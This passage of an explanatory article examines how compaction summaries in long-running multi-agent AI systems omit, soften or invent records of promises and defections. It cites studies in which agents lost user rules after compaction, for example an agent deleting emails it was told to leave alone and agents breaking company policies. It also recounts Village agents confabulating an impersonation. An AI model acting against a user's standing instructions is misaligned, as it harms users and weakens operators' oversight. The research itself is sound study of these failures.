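# How summarization distorts records of conflict in long-running societies of AI agents

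## What is a conflict history, and why do agents keep it as a summary?

An AI agent is a language model that runs in a loop, repeatedly taking an action and receiving the result. Some agents now run for months in groups that share a chat room or a project. A *conflict history* is the record of how the agents in such a group treat each other: who cooperated, who defected (gained at the expense of a partner or group it could have cooperated with), who made or broke a promise, who retaliated and who made amends.

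An agent needs a conflict history to decide whom to trust, but it can rarely read all of it because a language model can take in only a limited amount of text at once. Long-running agents therefore work mostly from a summary of their past that they or another model wrote earlier. If the summary omits a broken promise or blames the wrong agent for it, the next decision to help or refuse is based on that mistake.

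### The loop and the memory file

A language model keeps nothing from one call to the next, so any information an agent needs about earlier events must be in its current input.

The AI Village is a good example of how this works. AI Digest, a group that tracks what AI systems can do, started it in April 2025 with four agents that ran for two hours a day. In *What To Expect When You're Expecting (A World of Multi-Agent Systems)*, Kozobarich, an outside observer, reports 27 agents running eight hours a day. Each agent has its own computer, and they talk in a group chat while they pursue goals such as organizing an event or selling merchandise. Binksmith describes the loop each agent runs in *How the AI Village works*. The Village server sends the model a prompt with basic information about its situation and tools, then the agent's memory, then the latest events, which are chat messages, the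 agent's recent actions and its thoughts as it took them. The model replies with one action, such as a click or a chat message. The server carries it out, takes a screenshot and sends the model a new prompt.

Every turn adds text, which eventually fills the *context window*, the limited amount of text that a model can read at once. Even before the window is full, a model recalls details less accurately as its context grows, according to developer guidance from Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models.

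The usual remedy is *compaction*, which replaces older text in the context window with a shorter summary so that the agent can continue. In the process described in Anthropic's developer documentation (*Compaction*), Claude writes a summary when the conversation passes a set number of tokens (words or pieces of words), 150,000 by default. The software then drops everything before the summary, and Claude continues from there. Developers can also keep the last few turns word for word and summarize only the older ones (Anthropic, *Compaction overview*). *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) reports that most agent software starts compaction when the conversation fills 90 to 95 percent of the window, and that the model that does the work usually writes the summary too.

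In the Village, the server encourages an agent to "consolidate" after 40 actions and asks it to note everything it wants to remember from its current context. The note goes at the end of the agent's memory file, and a new session begins with that file in the prompt. Once the file exceeds a maximum length, the agent must rewrite it to be shorter. In AI Digest's *Improve your memory!* (2026), the organizers tell the agents that this rewriting is uncommon. They also limit how much an agent may cut. When Gemini 3.1 Pro tried to shrink a memory of about 13,500 characters to about 4,000, the system rejected the attempt and gave a minimum of 7,500.

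An agent may never note an event, or may note it and cut it later. The later cut is more of a problem because the agent is then working from its notes and can no longer see the events themselves. Ordinary compaction has the same problem, since the second summary is based on the first. *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs* (2026) gives some reason to worry about this. GPT-5.4 solved 19 abstract puzzles perfectly without memory, but its accuracy fell sharply when it relied on a memory that a model had repeatedly rewritten, even though correct solutions were available at every rewrite. The study used puzzles rather than conflicts, but the procedure is much the same.

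The *verbatim log*, the complete and unaltered record of what the agents said and did, survives all of this. AI Digest's *AI Village dataset* contains about 233,000 logged events and 123,000 chat messages, alongside about 165,000 memory records that the agents wrote for themselves. Inspect, the UK AI Security Institute's software for testing models, also keeps the two separate. According to UK AISI's *Compaction*, compaction changes only what the model sees, while the agent software retains the full history. But the agent does not act on the full log. A Village agent that suspects a gap can ask a search tool about a range of dates. Another model then reads the transcript for those dates and writes an answer, so the agent again receives a model's account of the events. The agent also has to suspect the gap before it will search, and Kozobarich found that the agents keep exhaustive records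 but seldom go back to them.

Some designers give agents a dedicated place to record conflict. *Emergence World* (Akkil, Kokku and colleagues, 2026) ran populations of agents in a simulated town for 15 days. The software automatically keeps a timestamped record of events for each agent, which the agent can query, and the agent writes its own diary. Each agent also has a separate store about every other agent, with entries for alliance, conflict, level of trust and recent interactions. It therefore doesn't have to reconstruct its opinion of a neighbor from raw memory, although the trust level is itself a very short summary.

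### Why reciprocity needs a record

Game theorists use the *prisoner's dilemma* to study the choice between helping and exploiting a partner. Two players choose at the same time whether to cooperate or defect. Here the payoffs are 5, 3, 1 and 0, and each cell gives the row player's payoff first.

| | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **Defect** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

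If the players meet only once, defecting scores higher whatever the partner does. It earns 5 instead of 3 if the partner cooperates, and 1 instead of 0 if the partner defects. Both players reason this way, so each gets 1 when they could have had 3 by cooperating.

Repetition can change the result, though constant defection remains stable if both players know in advance how many rounds there will be. In their 1981 paper *The Evolution of Cooperation*, the political scientist Robert Axelrod and the biologist William Hamilton wrote that a player must be able to recognize an earlier partner and remember something of their past meetings. A strategy is then a rule that sets the probability of cooperating, given the history so far. The best-known strategy is *tit-for-tat*, which cooperates in the first round and then copies the partner's previous move. Anatol Rapoport entered it in two computer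 tournaments that Axelrod held around 1980, and it won both.

Tit-for-tat can sustain cooperation if the game is likely enough to continue. Suppose that after each round another one follows with probability *w*. Against a tit-for-tat partner, a player that always cooperates earns 3 in every round, for an expected total of 3/(1 − *w*). A player that always defects earns 5 in the first round and 1 in each later round, for an expected total of 5 + *w*/(1 − *w*). Cooperation does at least as well when *w* is 1/2 or more. A player that alternates, starting with defection, earns 5, 0, 5, 0 and so on, for an expected total of 5/(1 − *w*²). Steady cooperation does at least as well as alternation when *w* is 2/3 or more. At *w* = 0.9, the expected totals are 30 for steady cooperation, about 26 for alternation and 14 for constant defection.

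All of this assumes that tit-for-tat players know what their partner did last time. They need to know only that one move, but the incentive to cooperate depends on it, because a player whose partner cannot tell defection from cooperation has no reason not to defect.

The record is also harder to keep outside the game, because actions in a shared project are not labeled "cooperate" or "defect". Agents deliver work late, explain themselves and apologize, and somebody has to decide whether work delivered a day late counts as a promise kept. When an agent relies on a summary, the *summarizer* (the model that writes the summary) has often already made that decision.

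### From log to summary to action

A little notation helps to keep the pieces apart. Let H be the log, a sequence of events in the order in which they happened. A summarizer reads H and produces a summary S. The agent then chooses its next action from S alone:

H → S → action

During a long run, events arrive in batches. The summarizer writes S₁ from the first batch, then S₂ from S₁ and the second batch, then S₃ from S₂ and the third. An event missing from S₁ cannot get into S₂ unless someone mentions it again in the second batch.

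Lin, Ning and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-based Agents Suffer from Hallucinations*, a survey of the errors that agents make, give the agent loop much the same form. In their model an agent cannot observe the true state of its environment, so it plans from a "belief state", its own picture of how things stand. It updates its memory *m* after each step from the previous memory, its last action *a* and its new observation *o*:

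*m*ₜ₊₁ = L(*m*ₜ, *a*ₜ, *o*ₜ₊₁)

The updated memory feeds the next belief state, and so an old mistake can shape a new plan.

"From S alone" is a simplification, because a Village agent also sees the recent chat, and another agent may remind it of something. The simplification is most accurate for events that have dropped out of the recent chat and that nobody mentions any more. These events make up most of a long conflict history.

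S can differ from H in several ways. *Omission* is leaving out an event that is in the log. *Softening* is describing an event as milder, less deliberate or less blameworthy than it was, and *exaggeration* is describing it as worse, more frequent or more certain than it was. *Fabrication* is adding an event that never happened, and *misattribution* is assigning a real event to the wrong agent or motive.

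### An invented example

The agents and events in this example are made up. Alder, Birch and Cedar work on separate projects and trade small favors.

| | When | Event |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Day 1, morning | Birch asks Alder to test its website today. In return, Birch promises to proofread Alder's report by noon on day 3. |
| 2 | Day 1, afternoon | Alder tests the website and sends Birch a list of faults. |
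| 3 | Day 2 | Cedar asks Birch for help with a spreadsheet. Birch helps for ten minutes. |
| 4 | Day 3, noon | The deadline passes. Birch has not opened the report. |
| 5 | Day 3, afternoon | Alder asks why. Birch answers that Cedar's spreadsheet took up all its time. |
| 6 | Day 4, morning | Birch asks Alder to test a new page. Alder refuses, because of the missed deadline. |
| 7 | Day 4, noon | Birch admits that it had the time, and apologizes. |
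| 8 | Day 4, afternoon | Birch proofreads the report. |
| 9 | Day 5, morning | Cedar asks Alder for an hour's help with a chart. |
| 10 | Day 5, morning | Birch again asks Alder to test the new page, and promises to proofread Alder's next chapter in return. |

The promise is event 1, the breach is event 4, and the excuse is event 5. Alder retaliates in event 6. Birch apologizes in event 7 and makes amends in event 8.

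Alder now has two requests to answer. Suppose it follows a version of tit-for-tat in which it helps a partner if it has no record of them or if their last recorded act toward it was cooperative, and refuses if that act was a defection. Suppose also that, as a precaution, Alder asks any partner with a broken promise on record to do their half of any new bargain first.

If Alder could read the full log, it would help Cedar. It would also agree to test Birch's page once Birch had proofread the chapter. In the next case, Alder instead reads a single line about events 1 to 8.

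| Distortion | Summary of events 1 to 8 | What Alder does on day 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Omission | "Birch promised to proofread Alder's report by day 3 and did not; Alder then refused to test Birch's page." | Helps Cedar, refuses Birch |
| Softening | "Birch got to Alder's report a little later than planned, and the two are on good terms." | Helps Cedar, tests Birch's page at once |
| Exaggeration | "Birch keeps breaking its promises to Alder and lies when Alder asks why." | Helps Cedar, refuses Birch |
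| Misattribution | "Cedar kept Birch from proofreading Alder's report on time; Birch has since done the work." | Refuses Cedar, tests Birch's page at once |

Every statement in the first summary is true. Birch did miss the deadline, and Alder did refuse. The summary omits only the apology and the late proofreading, but that is enough to restart a quarrel that had ended on day 4. A different omission could lead Birch to retaliate instead. If Birch's summary included Alder's refusal but not the missed deadline, the refusal would seem unprovoked to Birch, and if Birch tends to reciprocate, it would refuse Alder in return.

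The softened line does no harm if Birch keeps its new promise. If Birch breaks the promise, Alder will have tested a page for nothing, without knowing it was taking a risk.

Exaggeration and omission happen to produce the same refusal here. They would come apart later. Strict tit-for-tat forgives after one good turn, so under that rule a single favor from Birch would mend matters in both cases. An agent that weighs how often a partner has defected would hold out much longer after reading that Birch "keeps breaking" promises, when the log contains one breach. (The exaggerated line also lacks the apology. Distortions will often come mixed like this.)

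The misattribution is perhaps the easiest of the four to make, because it only requires taking Birch's excuse as fact. Birch withdrew the excuse on day 4, so a summarizer that ran on the evening of day 3 would have found it in the log with no withdrawal. Only event 3, with its ten minutes of help, contradicts the excuse, and a summarizer that missed the connection could record the excuse as fact. The next summarizer, using that summary, might let the blame stand. Cedar, which has no quarrel with Alder on record, meets a refusal it did nothing to deserve.

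### Why an old grievance may look unimportant

These errors could be random, but there is also reason to expect summaries to leave things out, at least when they are meant to help finish a task.

Developers write compaction prompts to help models continue unfinished work. Anthropic's default prompt says the summary is meant to provide continuity so that the model can keep making progress on the task, and it requests "the state, next steps, learnings etc". An older default prompt, which Anthropic has since retired, includes a line for "Any promises made to the user" but none for promises that agents make to one another. The default prompt that UK AISI describes covers the task overview, the current state, important discoveries, next steps and context to preserve. A summarizer could include a grievance as context to preserve, but nothing in these instructions directs it to do so.

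In the example, by the evening of day 4, Birch has proofread the report and no agent owes another anything. A summarizer looking for what remains to be done may leave out all of events 1 to 8, although Alder will need them the next morning, when Birch makes a new promise.

Salle and colleagues propose this mechanism for a different kind of content, the rules a user sets for a task. They suggest that a model writing a compaction summary keeps what it needs to continue, and that it can continue without the rules, though perhaps not correctly. The models dropped many of the rules even though the prompt explicitly asked for constraints that should persist. They also note that after compaction an agent can recover its progress from its files, but not a rule that existed only in the conversation. A grievance seems similar in both ways. An agent can finish the day's work without it, and it leaves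 no trace in the half-written program or the draft report.

For grievances, this remains a hypothesis. Salle and colleagues present their explanation as a conjecture, and the agents in their experiments worked alone, so they had no partners to hold grievances against. Two considerations also weigh against it. The Village's consolidation prompt is broader than the compaction prompts because it lets agents note whatever they want to remember. And where agents depend on each other's work, a partner's reliability is arguably part of the task's state, so a good summarizer would record it for that reason alone.

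If the hypothesis is right, summaries should retain debts that are still open, because an undelivered report blocks further work, and lose the ones that the agents have settled. They should also lose the blame sooner than the outcome. Claude Opus 4.5's description of its own memory in the Village, quoted by Kozobarich, fits this second prediction: "My memory preserves the conclusions and discards the generative middle". But one agent's comment on itself is weak evidence. An easy, direct test would be to give a summarizer the same log twice, asking once for what it needs to finish the task and once for how each agent has treated the others, and compare which of the ten events appear in each summary.

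## What do summaries leave out?

Researchers have studied omission mainly by testing whether summaries keep the rules a user gives an agent, and less often by testing project facts or ordinary conversation. Rules are easy to test because an experimenter can put one in a long conversation, have the agent compact its context, and check whether the summary still contains it. Summaries often omit the rule. These experiments did not involve broken promises between agents, so further argument is needed to apply their results to records of conflict.

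### How often rules disappear

Salle and colleagues ran coding agents on ProgramBench, a benchmark in which an agent must rebuild an existing program from scratch. The first message of each task sets three rules: the agent must not copy the original program into its submission, must not use the internet, and must write an original implementation. After compaction, the agent can see a rule only if the summary restates it. A second model, Claude Sonnet 5, read each summary in isolation and judged which rules it still contained.

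On average, the first summary lacked 0.92 of the three rules, the tenth lacked 1.93 and the thirtieth lacked 2.65. One of the researchers labeled 110 summaries without seeing the judge's verdicts and agreed closely with the judge. In 16 of their 21 disagreements, the judge had marked a rule as present that the researcher could not find, so the true averages are probably a little higher.

The number of rules dropped varied widely by model. GPT-5.3-Codex dropped an average of 2.73 of the three rules per summary and lost all three in 80 percent of its summaries. GPT-5.4 dropped 1.76 on average. Claude Opus 4.6 dropped 0.51 and never lost all three. Opus also compacted much less often than the GPT models at the lowest threshold in the study. The late summaries therefore come mostly from models that drop more rules, which may explain part of the rise in the average from 0.92 to 2.65 described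 above.

The same researchers looked at 44 real sessions between programmers and coding agents, from a collection called SWE-chat. They extracted 269 constraints that users had set and checked each one against the next summary. The summaries kept 81 percent of them overall, but the losses were very uneven:

| Kind of constraint | Share dropped |
|---|---|
| What to build | 6.2% |
| How the agent should work | 35.9% |
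| What the agent should leave alone | 36.8% |

Only 3 of the 269 constraints came out contradicted, so these summaries hardly ever reversed an instruction. They just stopped mentioning it.

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Context Compaction*, report far heavier losses. They wrote 15 standing instructions, such as one to show the user every message before sending it, and inserted them into 150 long conversations and work sessions. After one compaction, the summaries retained 17 percent of the instructions on average. The set-up probably explains some of the gap between 17 and 81 percent. Most of the summarizers were smaller models, the instructions often had nothing to do with the surrounding conversation, and originals of 100,000 tokens were on average 182 times as long as their summaries. But the researchers also tested 126 constraints that occurred naturally in software projects,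 and no summarizer kept more than 28.6 percent of those.

Their experiments suggest what makes a summary more likely to keep an instruction. Summaries kept around 90 percent of instructions in some 10,000-token sessions, but this share fell steadily as sessions grew, while the summaries stayed about the same size. Recent instructions were also kept more often. In sessions with many tool calls, one version of the gpt-oss-120b summarizer kept 36 percent of the instructions from the user's first message, 57 percent of those from the middle and 80 percent of those from the last message. Calling an instruction important helped somewhat, and repeating it helped a lot up to about ten times but hardly at all beyond thirty.

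### What agents do once the rule is gone

Wang and colleagues tested whether an agent would behave well even with a rule missing, after press reports of an agent that had deleted a user's messages against instructions. They gave gpt-oss-120b an inbox of 460 emails and asked it to suggest what to delete, adding "don't act until I tell you to". The inbox exceeded the context limit, so compaction happened partway through. The agent then received a bland prompt such as "Continue", which did not authorize it to delete anything.

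Before compaction, the agent deleted nothing in any of 100 sessions. Afterwards, it deleted emails in 30 of them. The summary had lost the constraint in 75 sessions, and the agent deleted emails in 28 of those (37 percent), compared with 2 of the 25 sessions (8 percent) where the constraint survived. These figures are less certain than they look, because the researchers made only 20 summaries and continued each with five different prompts. When they restated the constraint in the first message after compaction, the agent deleted emails in 13 of 100 sessions.

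In *Governance Decay*, Chen (2026) ran a larger test on seven models. Each session began with a company rule, such as a ban on emailing anyone outside the company, followed by a series of harmless tasks and then a request that broke the rule, such as sending a contract to an outside lawyer. The agents never carried out the request when the rule was in view, but they did so in 30 percent of sessions after one compaction. With no rule at all, they did so in 47 percent, so compaction had undone well over half of the rule's effect.

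Nearly all of the increase in violations involved rules that a model could not have guessed. The violation rate rose by 50 percentage points for arbitrary company policies, such as a spending limit, and by 6 points for norms that models tend to follow from training, such as refusing to disclose a customer's social security number.

Compaction changes many things at once, so the rise in violations alone does not show that the missing rule caused it. The agent might cope badly with long sessions, or the summary might push it toward finishing the task. Chen separated these explanations with two experiments.

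In the first, GLM-5.1 received the full session of about 5,900 tokens, including the rule, and never violated it, so length alone did not cause the violations. Chen then gave the model a summary without the rule, and it violated the rule in 60 percent of trials. When Chen put the rule back into the same summary, the model never violated it. Nothing else in the summary had changed, so the missing rule must explain the difference, at least in this model.

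The second experiment separated the model that writes the summary from the model that acts on it. Chen paired three summarizers with three acting models and ran 15 trials for each pair, using only the arbitrary company policies. The table shows the share of trials with a violation.

| Summary written by | DeepSeek acts | GLM acts | Claude acts |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 93% | 53% | 33% |
| GLM | 13% | 7% | 7% |
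| Claude | 60% | 53% | 47% |

GLM violated the rules in 7 percent of trials when it worked from its own summaries and in 53 percent when it worked from DeepSeek's. DeepSeek's violation rate fell from 93 percent with its own summaries to 13 percent with GLM's. Chen concludes that violations depend on the summarizer and not the agent. That is a little too strong, because Claude violated the rules in only 33 percent of trials with DeepSeek's summaries, compared with DeepSeek's 93 percent. But the summarizer does matter more on average, with violation rates ranging from 9 to 60 percent across summarizers and from 29 to 55 percent across acting models.

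In a society of agents, how reliably an agent keeps its commitments may depend heavily on the model that maintains its memory, even though that model never takes part in the agent's dealings. Two agents that run on the same model could treat a partner quite differently if different models maintain their memories.

Omitting a rule from a summary can lead agents to break it, but they sometimes also break rules they still have. In a sample of sessions with ordinary compaction, scored by majority vote of three judge models, Chen found no violations in the 18 sessions where the rule survived and violations in 40 percent of the 63 where it did not. However, in *When LLMs Forget What They Believe*, Zhu and Yuan (2026) tested models on instructions in long dialogues and found that in 88.6 percent of failures the model could still repeat the instruction it was failing to follow. The inbox agent also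 deleted emails in 13 sessions even after a reminder.

Some violations in compacted sessions do not come from compaction. In the ProgramBench runs, the agents that cheated had started before the first summary. Salle and colleagues suggest that violations might even cause summaries to omit rules, since an agent in the middle of a forbidden action may have little incentive to restate the rule against it. Their data cannot settle this, but if they are right, an agent that has just let a partner down might also record that event poorly when it writes its own memory.

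### Keeping rules outside the summary

To keep rules from disappearing when a summarizer rewrites them, the agent software can exclude them from summarization, which Chen calls *constraint pinning*. The software copies each rule into a protected store that is left out of compaction, inserts the rules word for word after every summary, and checks that they are still there. In the main experiment, this brought violations back to zero for all seven models and added about 47 tokens per compaction. It still worked when the relevant rule was among 15 irrelevant ones.

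A pinned rule could make an agent overcautious, so Chen also tested permitted versions of the same actions, such as emailing a colleague or buying something under the spending limit. Agents with pinned rules completed 99 percent of these permitted actions, compared with 90 percent for agents that had the rule in ordinary context.

Agent software usually leaves the system message, a block of standing instructions from the developer, out of compaction. Chen found no increase in violations for rules placed there, but violations rose by 45 points when the same rules arrived as an entry in the agent's memory. Dealings between agents reach the context as chat messages and memory entries, so they lack this protection.

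Pinning requires someone to identify what to pin. Wang and colleagues automated that step with a small model, Qwen3.5-9B, which reads each user message as it arrives and adds any lasting instruction to a separate list. The list contained between 90 and 95 percent of the planted instructions, and agents that received it chose the compliant action in 93 to 96 percent of test questions. Asking the ordinary summarizer to take special care to keep constraints was much less effective, and it kept fewer than 40 percent of them in the multi-turn chats.

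Neither system, as it stands, would capture a conflict history. The Qwen extractor reads only what the user writes, and Chen's method requires a rule that the software can quote, but there may be no sentence to quote for a breach. Another problem is deciding when to remove an entry. A spending limit stays valid until someone changes it, whereas "Birch broke its promise" becomes misleading, though still true, once Birch has apologized and done the work.

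### What goes missing from conversations

Quarrels resemble ordinary dialogue more than rules because they unfold over several messages from different speakers. In *DIAL-SUMMER*, Ramnath, Chitsazan and colleagues (2026) had human annotators compare Llama-3.3-70B's summaries of 192 short chats between a person and an AI assistant with the original chats. Although the prompt asked for all necessary details, 29.7 percent of the summaries left out at least one entire turn (not counting greetings), most often one from the middle of the chat. The researchers also found that 73.4 percent missed some detail, though they call that standard extremely harsh. None of the chats had more than 20 turns, so the model left things out even when it had little to compress.

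Meetings are harder to summarize. *You need to MIMIC to get FAME* (2025) rates the severity of omissions at 3 out of 5 for summaries of an established collection of meetings, and at 4 out of 5 for simulated English-language meetings where relevant information is scattered across speakers. In *Re-FRAME the Meeting Summarization SCOPE*, Kirstein, Kumar and colleagues (2025) reduced omission by 2 points on the same kind of scale by having the model extract and rank individual facts before writing the summary. This is encouraging for records of conflict, provided the model ranks grievances as important.

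There is little evidence on whether summaries leave out promises, partly because evaluators have not always checked for omissions. The grading instructions in *Incremental Summarization for Customer Support via Progressive Note-Taking and Agent Feedback* (2025) cover whether a summary correctly reports the follow-up action that a support worker promised, but they explicitly exclude completeness. A summary that omits the promise can therefore pass.

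A summary can also include a task but not correctly record who agreed to do it. Porada, Tripathi and colleagues (2026) simulated whole organizations in *OSynth*, so they knew exactly who had agreed to do what. A system built on OpenAI models assigned 48.5 percent of the tasks to the right person when given only the audio of one meeting, and 69.0 percent when also given emails, slides and voice samples. Some of these errors must come from confusing voices, which would not happen in a text chat. Still, if the record of a promise names the wrong agent, it is of little use to the agent who relied on that promise.

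Summaries may also leave out the fact that accounts conflict. *The Rashomon Wikipedia* (2026) finds that when models summarized conflicting accounts of historical events, standard prompts produced a consensus that the sources did not contain. A prompt that told the model to preserve the conflict was better at keeping the disagreement and attributing each version to its source. Suppose Alder says that Birch missed a deadline and Birch says that they never agreed on one. A summary that records only a "scheduling mix-up" omits the fact that the two accounts differ, which a later reader would need to judge either of them.

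The evidence on minority views is firmer, although the effect is small. *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025) tested 18 models on summaries of public opinions about policy and technology. On two questions with 1,000 opinions each, participants said whether they thought most people disagreed with them. A trained scoring model then rated, from 0 to 1, how well each summary represented each opinion. Opinions from people who thought they were in the minority scored lower, by up to 0.08 on tariffs and about 0.02 on how AI changes life. Randomly chosen groups of similar size differed from the rest by only 0.001 to 0.002, so the gap is probably real. But the scoring model agrees only moderately with human raters, and a gap this small does not mean the summaries left out minority views entirely.

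The victim of a defection is often alone in its view of what happened. Imel, Charradi and colleagues (2026), in *Rare, Relevant, and Still Wrong*, studied what happens when a group's discussion reaches a decision maker only as a short memory. In one of their cases, a supplier passed every safety inspection but took nine days to answer urgent repair calls. A memory that keeps only the inspection record contains nothing false but can still lead to the wrong choice. Across their tests, accuracy depended on the balance of evidence left in the memory.

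They found a further bias in how models read such a memory. The decision models gave extra weight to facts that carried the names of many agents. Removing the names raised accuracy by 13 to 24 points in the cases where misleading facts were widely shared and useful ones were known to a single agent. So even if a summary keeps Alder's complaint, a general opinion that Birch is reliable might outweigh it simply because more agents hold it. (The models in these tests were mostly small, and the facts concerned options such as suppliers, not fellow agents.)

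### How losses add up over many rewritings

If every item in a memory has the same chance *p* of surviving each rewriting, and each survival is independent of the last, then the share left after *n* rewritings is

*p*ⁿ

If each rewriting keeps 90 percent of the items (*p* = 0.9), about 35 percent remain after ten rewritings (0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.35). About half are gone after six or seven. Testing a single compaction can therefore be misleading, because a summarizer that keeps 90 percent of its material looks quite careful when judged on one summary.

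The next table compares the ProgramBench figures with this formula. It shows the average share of rules present in each summary beside two fixed rates, 0.9 and the 0.69 that would match the first compaction.

| Rewriting | Fixed rate 0.9 | Fixed rate 0.69 | ProgramBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 90% | 69% | 69% |
| 10th | 35% | 2% | 36% |
| 15th | 21% | 0.4% | 20% |
| 30th | 4% | under 0.1% | 12% |

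At the tenth rewriting, the measured share almost matches the 0.9 curve, but the losses were less even. Nearly a third of the rules disappeared in the first rewriting, and the next nine each removed about 7 percent of the remaining rules on average.

Dennis, Shabahang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Inference-Only Deployment*, found a similar pattern with project knowledge. They compressed each of ten long software conversations to a sixth of its length, added new work, and repeated the process twice more. A small model correctly answered 90.1 percent of questions about the original conversation when it could see all of it, 43.2 percent after the first cycle, and 36.8 percent after the third. With no context, it got 11.8 percent right. Measured above that baseline, the model kept 40 percent of the gain from seeing the full conversation after the first cycle and 32 percent after the third.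 If every cycle had removed the same share as the first, only about 6 percent would have remained.

One reason for a steep initial loss is that some items survive rewriting better than others. Suppose half of the items survive each rewriting with probability 0.99 and the other half with probability 0.5. The first rewriting leaves about 75 percent. If every item had the same survival probability of 0.745, about 5 percent would remain after ten rewritings, but here 45 percent remain because the fragile items disappear early and the robust ones persist. In conflict histories, an event's survival would then depend heavily on which group it belongs to, and one compaction might be enough to reveal the group.

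Summaries can also drop a group of facts all at once. *Delivery, Not Storage* (2026) describes a run in which Claude Haiku 4.5 received ten facts to remember and then audited a large body of code through 108 compactions. Two of the resulting summaries contained all ten facts, and the other 106 contained none. In a second run, the software reinserted the facts after every compaction, and 53 of 138 summaries contained all ten while the other 85 contained none. This evidence is suggestive at best, since there was only one run of each kind and the model was small. The ten facts also formed an obvious block that a summarizer could keep or discard whole.

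Whether summaries drop events separately or together matters for the record of a quarrel, because the events explain one another. Suppose a breach and the amends that followed it each have a 35 percent chance of surviving ten rewritings. If the losses are independent, both events survive 12 percent of the time and neither does 42 percent of the time. In 23 percent of cases only the breach survives, so the agent holds a grudge over something its partner has already made amends for. If the two events are always lost together, this never happens, because the agent has a record of either both or neither.

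Lost items also sometimes return, which the formula does not allow for. The two complete summaries in the first Haiku run appeared because the agent brought the ten facts back into view while searching for something else. One more compaction removed them again. In a group, a partner who mentions an old promise could also bring it back into view.

Losses might also accelerate. *What to Keep, What to Forget* (2026) argues that errors should grow faster than linearly with the number of summaries, because a mistake in one summary affects what goes into the next. An agent that can retrieve the original text avoids most of this. Few measurements over many cycles are available to test the prediction. Chen reports that violations rose from 0 to 78 percent over four rounds of compaction, and *KV-LTM* (2026) cites an earlier finding that three rounds lost 54 percent of a project's constraints. These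 figures give only the start and end points, so they reveal little about whether losses accelerate.

### From rules to promises and defections

Conflict histories may well suffer similar losses. Like the rules in these experiments, an old promise or defection is seldom part of the current task and leaves no trace in the agent's files. It usually lies far back in the context, where Wang and colleagues' summarizers did worst. It also resembles the company policies in Chen's experiment, which suffered most because the models had no prior inclination to follow them. A model may still refuse to reveal personal data after losing the rule against it, but no prior inclination can replace a lost record of what Birch did on day 3.

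Promises are the closer match because a promise, like a rule, constrains how an agent must act later. But some promises, such as "I will deliver the chart by noon," concern a piece of work, while others, such as "I will not change your files without asking," concern conduct. In the SWE-chat sessions, summaries dropped only 6.2 percent of the constraints on work, but dropped constraints on conduct at around six times that rate. Summaries will therefore probably keep the first promise more reliably than the second, at least until the chart is finished.

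The biggest weakness in the analogy between a user's rule and a defection is that a defection is an event. A user may state a rule once, in passing, but a serious breach tends to provoke a complaint, an excuse, a refusal and perhaps an apology. The log therefore mentions the breach repeatedly, and repetition improved retention in the tests by Wang and colleagues. A breach may also change the work itself, for example if a missing report holds up the other agents. And a summarizer asked what happened is roughly telling a story, and a betrayal is a natural thing to include in one.

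Dennis and colleagues offer some evidence against the idea that events are generally easier to keep than rules. After three compactions, the model correctly answered 31.5 percent of questions about a project's history and particulars, and 62.0 percent of questions about how the user likes to work. Part of that difference comes from guessing, since with no context the model got 7.7 percent of the project questions and 31.8 percent of the preference questions right. On a scale from the no-context score to the full-context score, the summaries preserved about 29 percent of the project knowledge and 51 percent of the preferences. However, the project items include many technical details, such as the address of a database, which nobody would expect to be as memorable as a quarrel. The result also seems at odds with the SWE-chat sessions, where instructions about how to work were among the first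 things lost. Whether rules or facts survive better evidently depends on the summarizer and the material.

Many defections consist of an agent failing to do its share, and summaries are most likely to miss these when nobody remarks on them. In the invented example, the log contains no message about Birch's broken promise until Alder complains. If Alder had said nothing, a summarizer would have had to remember the promise, notice the time and infer the breach. Openly hostile acts, such as deleting a partner's work, probably survive summarization better because they leave text behind.

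An agent may also not notice the gap. Zahn and Chana (2026), in *Facts as First Class Objects*, had Claude compress 2,000 facts about drugs to about a thirty-seventh of their length and then asked about 20 of them. Claude answered 40 percent correctly and said it no longer had the rest. That is good behavior, but it came in response to direct questions. When Birch asks Alder for another favor, no such question prompts Alder to check whether Birch has let it down before.

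## When do summaries invent, exaggerate or misattribute wrongdoing?

A record of conflict can also describe wrongdoing that never happened. Omissions sometimes cause this, because an agent may fill a gap in its memory with a guess. But a summarizer can make the same kind of error even when it has the whole log, for example by confusing two agents or repeating an accusation as fact.

Researchers have counted such errors in summaries of chats, answers to questions about meetings, and stored facts about a user. The evidence for false accusations between agents consists of single incidents, mostly from the AI Village.

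### How a false grievance enters a record

The entries in this table are invented.

| How the error arises | What the log contains | What the summary contains |
|---|---|---|
| Filling a gap | Alder's draft is missing from the shared folder, and nobody knows why. | "Birch deleted Alder's draft." |
| Merging two agents | Birch-2 overwrites Alder's file. | "Birch overwrote Alder's file." |
| Turning a suspicion into a fact | Alder wonders whether Birch is stalling. Birch then takes an hour to reply. | "Alder confirmed that Birch was stalling." |
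| Losing the words that marked doubt | "Birch may have skipped the tests." | "Birch skipped the tests." |
| Inferring a motive | Birch misses a deadline during an outage. | "Birch used an outage to get out of the work." |

Gap-filling is a familiar problem in the Village. An agent missing part of its history may make up a plausible explanation and treat it as true, Kozobarich reports. In one possible case, the agent Claude Opus 4.5 announced that somebody had impersonated it, and a reader later argued that it was only missing some context, according to *Claude Opus 4.5*, AI Digest's machine-written profile of the agent. The profile gives no details, but the agent had lost track of its own messages before. Two days after it joined, it answered several comments on its blog twice without realizing it, according to *The Best Lack All Conviction*, a post on the forum LessWrong. An agent that finds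 a message it does not remember writing might conclude that an impostor wrote it.

The same post describes Claude models in the Village mixing each other up. Claude Haiku 4.5 published an introduction claiming to be new on Day 238, the day Claude Opus 4.5 arrived. Haiku seems to have copied Opus's introduction. If an agent can mistake another agent's arrival for its own, it could presumably also mistake another agent's broken promise for its own. Similar names make this worse, since for a time the Village had one agent called "Claude Opus 4.5" and another called "Opus 4.5 (Claude Code)".

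### What happens to words of doubt

Some memory products use a language model to turn conversations into short, self-contained facts. In *Manufactured Confidence*, Kwon (2026) tested two of them, mem0 and LangMem, on casual remarks that a person called Alice had become an administrator. Both products stored the remark as fact in all ten trials, while a comparison system that kept every message word for word never did.

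Kwon calls the original remarks hedged, but the paper's example, "a user mentioned Alice was promoted", is only mildly tentative. In that case, the products mostly removed the source. They might better preserve a remark with an explicit "probably".

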